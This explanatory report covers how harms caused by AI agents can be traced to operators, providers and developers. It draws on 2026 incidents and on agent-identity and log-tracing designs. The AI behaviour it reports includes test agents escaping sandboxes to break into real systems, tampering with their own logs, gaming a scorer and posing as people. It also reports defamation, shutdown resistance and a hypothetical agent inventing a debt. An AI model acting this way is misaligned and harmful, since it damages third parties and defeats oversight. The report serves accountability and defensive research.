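# Tracing harm caused by AI systems to those responsible, and what this does to accountability, deterrence and retaliation

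## What does it mean to trace a harm to a responsible actor?

Traceability is the degree to which investigators can follow a harm back to a specific act and to the person or organisation responsible for that act. It has become a practical problem with the spread of AI agents. These are AI models connected to tools that let them send messages, run code or otherwise act outside a chat window. Investigators rarely reach certainty. They usually produce an attribution, which is a finding, held with some probability, that a particular actor was behind a particular act.

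In an invented case, a broadband company pays an outside agency to win back customers who cancel. The agency deploys an AI agent and instructs it to reduce cancellations. Messages that make people feel guilty work better than discounts, so the agent sends more and more of them. One former customer receives forty texts in nine days, under four different names. The agent also messages her employer, falsely calling her a bad debtor, and she loses a promotion because of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-retention agent that escalates to harassment in much the same way.

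Working back from the lost promotion, an investigator would have to establish:

1. the act, which here is the one message to the employer and none of the forty texts;
2. the running instance that sent it, since the agency had thirty copies of the agent at work that week, each with its own list of customers;
3. the account through which that instance called its model;
4. the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the agent running (the agency);
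5. the model provider, the company that hosts the model and answers calls to it;
6. the developer, the organisation that trained the model, which may be a different company from the host.

The broadband company does not appear on this list at all, although it paid for the campaign.

### Which system, which act, and who answers

People often merge three questions: which system acted, which act caused the harm, and who should answer for it. Suppose the agency's records prove that its agent sent the message to the employer. That identifies the system but not the cause of the lost promotion, because the agent may have picked up the false claim about a debt from a data broker's agent. Knowing the name and owner of both agents does not show which of them introduced the falsehood. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harms that involve several agents, treats this as the limit of existing tools.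 Identity registries and records of delegated authority show who was acting for whom, but finding the cause also requires analyzing what each agent did.

Even if that analysis also succeeds and shows that the agency's agent made up the debt, it does not settle who should answer for the harm. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) separate four senses of "responsible": being a cause of an event, having a task or duty that goes with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. For causes, they suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Many things pass this test in the broadband case, including the instruction to cut cancellations, the agency's failure to restrict whom the agent could write to, and whatever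 in the model's training left it prone to inventing a debt. Porter and colleagues stress that being a cause is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility but not sufficient for either. A negligence claim, for instance, also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a harm that falls within its scope.

A good record can establish which AI agent caused a harm without settling who is at fault. In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and command-line access. In one trial, someone other than the agent's owner (their word for the operator) asked it to protect a secret, and the agent disabled the email system to do so. The conversation logs left no doubt about which agent had acted or what it had done. The team still lists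 five candidates for fault, without choosing among them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the software framework that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure.

How easily a harm can be traced to someone is a poor guide to who is responsible for it. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, and she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. If investigators stop at the first person they can name, they will tend to stop at people who, like her, were closest to the event.

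### Why nobody holds all the evidence

The customer in the broadband case has the texts, their times and the phone numbers they came from, but none of this identifies the model, the session or the account. The model provider keeps a log, an automatic record of what a system received, produced and did, and when, which links each call to an account and a session. But the log covers only what passes through the provider's own systems, so a message the agent sent can look the same as a draft it discarded. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. An outside complaint does not close the gap, because it gives the provider no efficient way to find one session among the many running at the time. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, followed this pattern.

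The operator could link the model calls to the messages that went out, because it controls the agent's instructions and tools and can see both. It also has the most to lose by doing so. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that anyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, and will therefore prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace back to them. This applies to careful operators as well as malicious ones. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, there is no provider's log to search.

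Investigators can already use platform records, payments and court orders to trace a single case to an operator, as Chocron and colleagues accept. They argue that the problem is volume, because each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations and agents will produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They cite the growing backlog of reported software flaws and a forecast of the share of business applications that will contain agents, but they do not count agent incidents that went untraced.

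A case from February 2026 shows the gap from the victim's side. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) used public activity data to reconstruct a 59-hour stretch of activity, day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He could identify the act and, very probably, the system behind it, but not the operator. The operator came forward in the middle of the month, but only anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see all of its activity.

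The statement also left the cause of the attack unclear. In his follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human had posed as an agent. These are one victim's estimates, based partly on an account from the operator that nobody could check.

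### Thin and thick identity

"Which AI did it?" can mean two things, and Arbel and colleagues name each one. Thin identity ties every action of an AI system to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In the broadband case, thin identity leads to the agency, whether one copy of the agent was at work or thirty, as long as every copy can be traced there.

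Thick identity means sorting the AI systems themselves into separate, lasting agents, each with stable and coherent goals, and identifying which one acted. Arbel and colleagues want this because they expect that human liability will not cover every case. An employer cannot watch every employee all the time, so the law also punishes employees for their own wrongs. By the same reasoning, they argue, the law should be able to penalise an AI agent directly, for example by seizing assets it controls, when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. The argument requires the agent to adjust its behaviour in response to penalties, but does not require it to be conscious.

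Such a sanction works only if it reaches the right target, which they illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will work. Deterring the twins therefore requires knowing which case applies.

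That is very hard to know with software. A human being has one body, which stays with one set of aims. The agency in the invented case could copy its agent halfway through the campaign, memory included, and set the two copies to work on different customers. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether both copies would then be the original, and notes that a user may go on treating an agent as the same one after its model and server have changed. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that, when its user agrees to a faster Wi-Fi connection, starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. One could count the assistant and its copies as eighteen agents or as one. Months later, federal investigators ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the small agents that took part no longer exist.

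Philosophers have not agreed on what to count as a single AI actor. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews several candidates, including the model, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the thread that continues when a conversation passes from one model to another. Each would give a different number of actors for the same events. Experiments might help, since part of the question is whether copies pursue shared goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told in the prompt that no other copy existed. They take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. The evidence is slight because it rests on how models react to a change in the wording of a prompt.

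Tracing a harm to a person or organisation requires only thin identity. Porter and colleagues follow the standard legal view that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable. On that view, an inquiry must continue past the AI system until it reaches a person or organisation. Thick identity becomes necessary if the law starts to penalise AI systems themselves.

### Accountability, retaliation and the responsibility gap

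Accountability means others can call on an actor to explain what it did, and can blame or sanction it if the explanation is inadequate. Liability, which is narrower, means exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or an order to pay compensation. Deterrence means preventing harmful acts through the prospect of consequences for whoever commits them.

Individual retaliation is punishment or reprisal against the actor believed to have caused the harm, as when the customer sues the agency. Collective retaliation falls on a whole group because of one member's act, as would happen if phone networks responded to the broadband case by blocking every marketing agency that uses AI. The difference is in who suffers the reprisal, not how many people take part, so a thousand customers boycotting the one agency would still be individual retaliation. Either kind can rest on misidentification, which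 is blaming the wrong actor.

Even a complete and accurate trail can end without anyone to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that people can justly answer only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator for normal use. This division does not work for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. His example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker could not have predicted this, and the operator did nothing wrong. This is a responsibility gap, in which harm has occurred but nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Better logs would not close the gap, because recording what happened does not change the fact that nobody foresaw it. *The AI Criminal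 Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, over which users, developers and operators each have only partial control. Writers disagree about whether the gap can be closed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts those who think it cannot with those who would close it, for example by holding people vicariously responsible for what their machines do.

Much of the case for traceability rests on two claims that need testing. One is that traceability makes responsible behaviour more likely. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh argued that reputation and punishment keep people honest only if others know whom to punish or ignore, and that an agent nobody can tie to an operator escapes both. An operator who expects to be found has a reason to set limits before the agent starts work. That reason is weaker for operators who cannot foresee what their agents will do or whom no court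 can reach.

The other claim is that traceability makes collective retaliation less likely, because people who know exactly who harmed them have less reason to attack a whole group. Partial tracing may have the opposite effect. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, which fit many other people too, and kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

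## What did the AI intrusions of 2026 show about finding the source?

Hugging Face knew far more about the intrusion into its systems in July 2026 than Shambaugh knew about the attack on him, but at first it could not name the operator either. The operator was OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The agents under test left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was also the developer and the model provider, so it held nearly all the records that Hugging Face lacked, but it still took a week to realise that its own agents had broken in.

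OpenAI gave the main dates in a technical report in August:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
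| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two investigations turn out to match. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the customer enquiry to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

### What Hugging Face could see

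By 16 July Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical account, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That period starts before OpenAI's because it includes preparation on other people's computers. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' own logs from one of those computers and matched them against its platform's logs, giving it a level of detail about the attack that few victims will have.

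Hugging Face could not identify the attacker's model from the record. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no log with a provider to help trace them. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whether a provider's log existed.

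The visible trail also led to the wrong people. The agents worked from a computing environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they stored stolen material in an account belonging to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. Neither had anything to do with the attack. An investigator who stopped at the last computer before Hugging Face would have misidentified the culprit. Hugging Face itself had to correct what it had published about a third party on 30 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had no part in running it at OpenAI, according to the text that Schneier quotes.

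Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into a major platform but not whose it was. Schneier says that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

### What the three matches proved

OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. It reports that the activity that set off the 19 July alert played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, there would have been no such alert, though Hugging Face's investigators might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI another way. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked odd network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

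While following up the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. So OpenAI's agents held secrets that Hugging Face's attacker had also taken. This did not yet prove that the agents were the attacker, because some of the Hugging Face credentials they used had been exposed on the internet, where two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. OpenAI said only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident.

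Hugging Face had also found the hostname (a machine's network name) of a software server that OpenAI ran for its research. Unlike the credentials, the hostname pointed to a particular company. But a hostname does not show who controls the machine. An outsider who had taken over the server, or who wanted to frame OpenAI, might have left the same trace.

The third match was the Organization 1 account, which appeared in both investigations. OpenAI had identified it as a place where its agents stored material between 9 and 13 July. On its own this is weak evidence too, because the login for the account had leaked and anyone could have used it. The three matches together are much stronger evidence, because a coincidence would require a second intruder who used the same leaked account, took the same credentials and left the name of OpenAI's server behind, all within a few days.

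OpenAI used its internal records to trace the theft to agents in particular test runs. This allowed it to attribute most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which later took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

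The transcripts also changed the account of why the agents did it. Hugging Face had inferred from the traces on its side that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face was right about what the agents did but probably wrong about their motive, and better logs of its own platform would not have helped it identify the motive.

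Outsiders can check this attribution better than most others because the victim and the culprit each held part of the evidence and both published. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, and it supplied the transcripts. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs of their own actions, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on such records. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, which matters more for judging fault than for establishing whose agents they were.

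### Victims who had noticed nothing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional target had entered the systems of a real organisation. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April.

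Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the other when it published its findings three days later. The intrusions were not trivial. In one, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic gives no sign that anyone had traced it to the company before the company came forward.

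Anthropic found the harmful acts in transcripts of its own runs and then looked for the people harmed, the reverse of an ordinary investigation. Nobody could have started with the victims, because they did not know there was anything to investigate.

The July figures are out of date because Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It dated from January 2026 and brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

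The result is some evidence that serious cases at Anthropic were rare. It is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests, because Anthropic relied on its own model to find misconduct by its models, and had missed one incident in four on its first attempt while claiming much less. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

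Anthropic also retracted part of its explanation for the attacks, though there was never any doubt about which model had carried out which attack. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had said about its own beliefs.

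### An agent posing as several people

In the cases so far, the developer found the evidence of what its own models had done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was instead an operator, using models that companies had developed. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Tor hides the sender from the recipient, but whoever runs the sender's network can notice that Tor is being used.

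According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scanning and manual checks, and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

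The people the agent dealt with had much less information. The agent had invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Both realised the code was not what it seemed, but they could see only a set of accounts that appeared to belong to people. AISI linked those accounts to a test run by the British government, then worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

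Unlike the anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case, AISI had detailed records and chose to come forward under its own name.

### One testing company behind several cases

Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents, and in both cases the press reported them before the companies did or on the same day. In August Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service during a test by Irregular, which runs security evaluations for AI developers. The Information had reported the breach earlier that day, according to CTV News. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, The News reports.

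In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during another of Irregular's tests. Irregular reviewed its own work after the Hugging Face disclosure and told the developers concerned in late July. Google says it then investigated and informed the owners of the affected systems and the federal authorities, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. Google confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the last AI developers to disclose such a breach.

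*Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (Origo, 2026) reports that Google justified its silence by saying that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. The public still does not know which companies Gemini broke into or which version was responsible, though Google says it was not the newest. Outsiders can therefore trace the intrusions to Google but not to a specific version of Gemini, and they cannot check the claim that nothing was damaged.

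These disclosures are connected, so they don't separately confirm that companies can trace what their agents do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI, too, announced on 4 August that Irregular and AISI had each identified incidents involving its models. Irregular's test environments therefore link incidents at four developers, and both Irregular and Anthropic reviewed their records because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Much of the list traces back to a single alert at OpenAI on 19 July, and only AISI's discovery clearly began with an alert of its own.

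### Finding the source from outside

One case from 2026 began with an internet search rather than a company's own records. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were looking online for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Agents had been using the site as a message board since May. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carries the Reuters account.

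The researchers had three kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the user names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to the company. Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. And OpenAI employees had visited the site after the activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. All three are easy to explain in other ways. Anyone can pick a user name, many companies rent computers from Azure, and employees may visit a site because they heard about odd activity there.

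OpenAI's response is probably stronger evidence. It told Reuters at first that it could not comment on findings it had not reviewed. But it also said that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and, based on its own analysis, disputed an outside expert's description of the episode as hacking. A company with no connection to the agents probably would not have such an analysis. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks. OpenAI denied a further claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

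The wiki case shows that outsiders can sometimes find the likely source, at least when agents write at length in public under revealing names. But according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the researchers said that the agents' reasoning, which only the company would hold, would be much better evidence of why they behaved as they did.

### When the operator is hiding

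The intrusions by Claude, Gemini and Meta's model were accidents during tests. Someone who deliberately uses a hosted model to attack also leaves records with the model provider, but has good reason to open the account under a false name.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it identified and banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

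Anthropic published more about how the campaign worked than about who was behind it. It described the stages of the operation and how the human attackers and the model divided the work, and estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of it. It did not publish technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, or explain in any detail how it linked the customer accounts to a Chinese state group. Security researchers objected that outsiders could not check the attribution or search their own networks for the same attackers.

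The criticism is fair, though it does not show that Anthropic was wrong. A provider may have good reasons to withhold its evidence, since publishing it shows attackers how they were detected. But its account logs can prove only that certain accounts sent certain requests. Linking those accounts to a government takes other evidence, and the public has only Anthropic's word for that link. In the Hugging Face case, the victim could confirm the link from its own records, and the culprit had admitted it.

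Google published even less about a case in May 2026. Its threat intelligence group reported that it had seen hackers use an AI-made exploit for a previously unknown software flaw for the first time. eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* notes that Google named neither the hackers nor the model, and said only that it did not believe the model was Anthropic's Mythos or its own Gemini.

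### What is missing from the sample

In the testing incidents that companies and AISI confirmed, the decisive evidence came from whoever had run the agents or hosted the model, and the public learned of it because that organisation was willing to talk or because a journalist had found out. These incidents suggest only that an operator or model provider can usually tell which system did what if it keeps full transcripts, searches them and is willing to disclose what it finds. This may take months, as Anthropic did not notice the January 2026 intrusion until August.

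The cases cannot show how often tracing succeeds. Most of them became public through the organisation responsible, so an intrusion with an unknown source was unlikely to be listed. The list would also miss intrusions that the victim never noticed and the operator never looked for, and any that an operator found and kept to itself. Some operators do appear to keep incidents quiet. Google knew about its incidents for weeks before the press asked, and according to Reuters, cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki incident until Reuters made it public. Nobody knows how many other operators have stayed quiet, and a malicious one would have far more reason to do so than a company whose test went wrong.

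## How can an agent's action be traced to its operator?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could match harmful acts to their own agents because they had run the agents and kept the transcripts. A victim starts with only a message or an intrusion and needs a link to the operator. The operator can provide one in advance by giving the agent credentials to show to whoever it deals with. If the agent has none, investigators have to look for a link in the model provider's logs or in whatever the agent left behind.

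### Agent IDs

An agent ID is an identifier attached to an agent that lets people find its operator, either directly or through an authority. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that such identifiers could link an action to an agent's user and developer. A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out a design.

Chan and colleagues compare an agent ID to the tail number of an aircraft, which identifies one particular plane rather than a model such as the Boeing 747, and can be used to look up that plane's history of repairs and incidents. They want to identify each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session with it. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions, or if an attacker hijacks one of them.

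Coarser labels don't distinguish between copies of the same agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats the hash of a model's weights, a short code computed from those weights, as only a partial identifier, because every agent built from the same release shares it. In the invented broadband case, all thirty copies of the agency's agent would have the same hash and probably the same account with the model provider. A separate ID for each copy would identify the one that wrote to the employer.

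An ID combines a unique string of characters with attributes, which might include the system's safety documentation, earlier incidents involving the same instance, or the ID of the agent that created it. This last attribute would help an investigator who has traced an action only as far as one of many short-lived copies. Different parties can see different attributes, so a website might learn only that the agent has a registered operator, while a court could obtain the operator's name.

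An agent's ID is a string of characters that anyone can copy, so the recipient needs a way to check it. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of fraud. First, an attacker might alter a genuine ID in transit, which ordinary encrypted connections already prevent. Second, an attacker might invent an ID and pass it off as the work of a reputable issuer. A digital signature prevents this, because only the issuer holds the private key needed to produce it, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. Third, an attacker might copy a genuine ID onto a different agent, which is harder to stop because the signature is still valid. The remedy is to bind the ID to each output, so that the check fails if someone moves the ID to another output. None of these measures helps once an attacker has stolen the keys, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists theft among the limits of agent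 IDs.

Operators have little reason to adopt IDs unless someone asks for them. Chan and colleagues suggest that services handling financial transactions could slow down agents that lack an ID, while still letting them in. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, services that deal only with agents could require one. An ID requirement is harder to enforce for a service that also deals with people, because an agent without an ID can pose as a human, as AISI's test agent did.

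### Proof of who sent the agent

An ID can show which agent is acting without showing that anyone authorised it to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add that proof by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. Many websites already use these protocols to let people log in through another company's account, or to let a calendar application read their airline bookings. The extended version works as follows:

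1. The operator logs in to an identity service, which issues a token (a small signed file) containing information about the operator. This is the same token that an ordinary login produces.
2. The operator registers the agent with the identity service. The agent gets a token of its own, with a unique identifier and, if wanted, a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The operator signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
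4. The agent presents these tokens to a website.
5. The website checks the operator's signature, confirms with the identity service that the other two tokens are valid, and makes sure that the permission is still in force and covers the request.

In the broadband case, an employee of the agency might sign a token that lets one copy of the agent text five hundred named customers until the end of the month. A messaging service that checked the token would refuse to deliver a message to a customer's employer, who is not on the list. If the service delivered it anyway, its records would lead to the agency. But if the agent used an ordinary email account to write to the employer, nobody would ask for a token.

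South and colleagues want operators to express the permission mainly as a list of the data and tools the agent may use. Ordinary software can enforce such a list, whereas a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" in several ways. An investigator can also use the list afterwards to compare what the agent did with what its operator had allowed.

An action can be traced to an operator only as reliably as the login identifies that operator. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account as well as to a stronger form of digital identity, but an email account in a false name doesn't identify the operator. A valid token also doesn't show whether the agent told the truth. The agency's agent could invent a debt without exceeding its permissions.

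### Where the standards stand

Everyday practice is well behind these designs. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in *Back to the Future* that people commonly give agents their passwords, or let agents run under the users' accounts on the users' computers. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes, a log may then record that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent was using it. Many agents also carry API keys, strings of characters that give software access to a service. These keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

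NIST began work on standards for agent identity in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth and asked for comments on how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. They limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and excluded agents from untrusted sources, so it doesn't cover most victims, who are dealing with somebody else's agent.

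NIST has since widened the work to include consumer-facing agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In October it published ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). They call for every agent to have an identity of its own that leads back to whoever launched it, and for a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

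Two narrower projects are further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which matters because a stolen token points to its rightful owner rather than the thief. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a way for automated programs to sign their requests to websites. Under its draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a website can look up a program's public key in a directory at a standard address and use it to check the signature. In August, this draft replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), which Meunier and Major had written as individuals. A valid signature would show who holds the key, but that may be the company running the agents rather than the customer who instructed one of them.

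In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. It is still too early. NIST is looking for baseline requirements, and its guidance is voluntary.

### Splitting the link between two agencies

Operators may have good reasons not to show their names to every website their agents visit. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides the operator's name from websites but lets the authorities recover it. Its public launch was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. The paper is by people who built the system or work for the institutions behind it, and this pre-launch version contains no operating data.

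He and colleagues call the design split-knowledge binding. A person first proves their identity, including by a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. That service sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a separate government body, and confirms that the person is real without giving the name. The person then registers an agent with the Center. Afterwards the two halves of the link are in different places:

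- The Ministry can connect the reference number to a name, but does not know about the agent.
- The Center can connect the reference number to the agent, but does not know the name.

When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a signed proof that it belongs to a verified person. The service checks the proof and keeps it. If the agent later turns out to have caused harm, the proof shows which agent made the call. A legal authority can then order the Center to hand over that agent's reference number, and separately order the Ministry to identify the person with that number. Only the legal authority sees both which number belongs to the agent and which person belongs to the number.

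Law and administrative practice keep the halves apart, and no cryptographic safeguard would stop an improper request. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. The victim cannot identify anyone herself and has to persuade the authorities to open a trace.

A straw principal, who registers agents on someone else's behalf, can hide the real operator without breaking any part of the system. Suppose a fraudster pays a student to pass the face scan and register the fraudster's agents. Every signature is genuine and every record is accurate, so a lawful trace leads to the student. Investigators would then have to find the fraudster by ordinary means, perhaps by tracing the payment to the student. Because the system checks identity only once per person, the student can register any number of agents without another scan. He et al. expect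 a black market in verified identities, since other real-name systems have produced one.

A trace can also lead to the right person without showing which of their agents acted. A registered agent may share its key with the agents it creates, and their signatures are then identical.

Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote. Only services that demand proof of registration would shut out an unregistered agent, and someone who receives a threatening text message has no way to demand that proof.

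### Searching the model provider's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing agents that carry no credentials, without the operator's help. An investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. If the agent uses a hosted model, it will normally pass the material to that model, and the signal will appear in the provider's log next to an account number.

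In the broadband case, it might work like this:

1. **Placing the signal.** The former customer complains to her phone network. With her agreement, the network's abuse team answers one of the texts and mentions an invented order number, KV-7731-QM. The agent has to read the answer in order to respond.
2. **Setting the time window.** The team notes when the agent received the answer and allows a margin on either side for delays and differences between clocks.
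3. **Asking the providers.** The team sends the order number and the time window to each model provider taking part. Providers accept such requests only from authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, and keep a record of them.
4. **Searching the log.** Each provider searches only the sessions that were active in the window. The team never sees the contents of other customers' sessions.
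5. **Returning the match.** A provider that finds the order number has found the session and the account. It can warn the agency or suspend the account, or it can disclose the account holder through a legal process.

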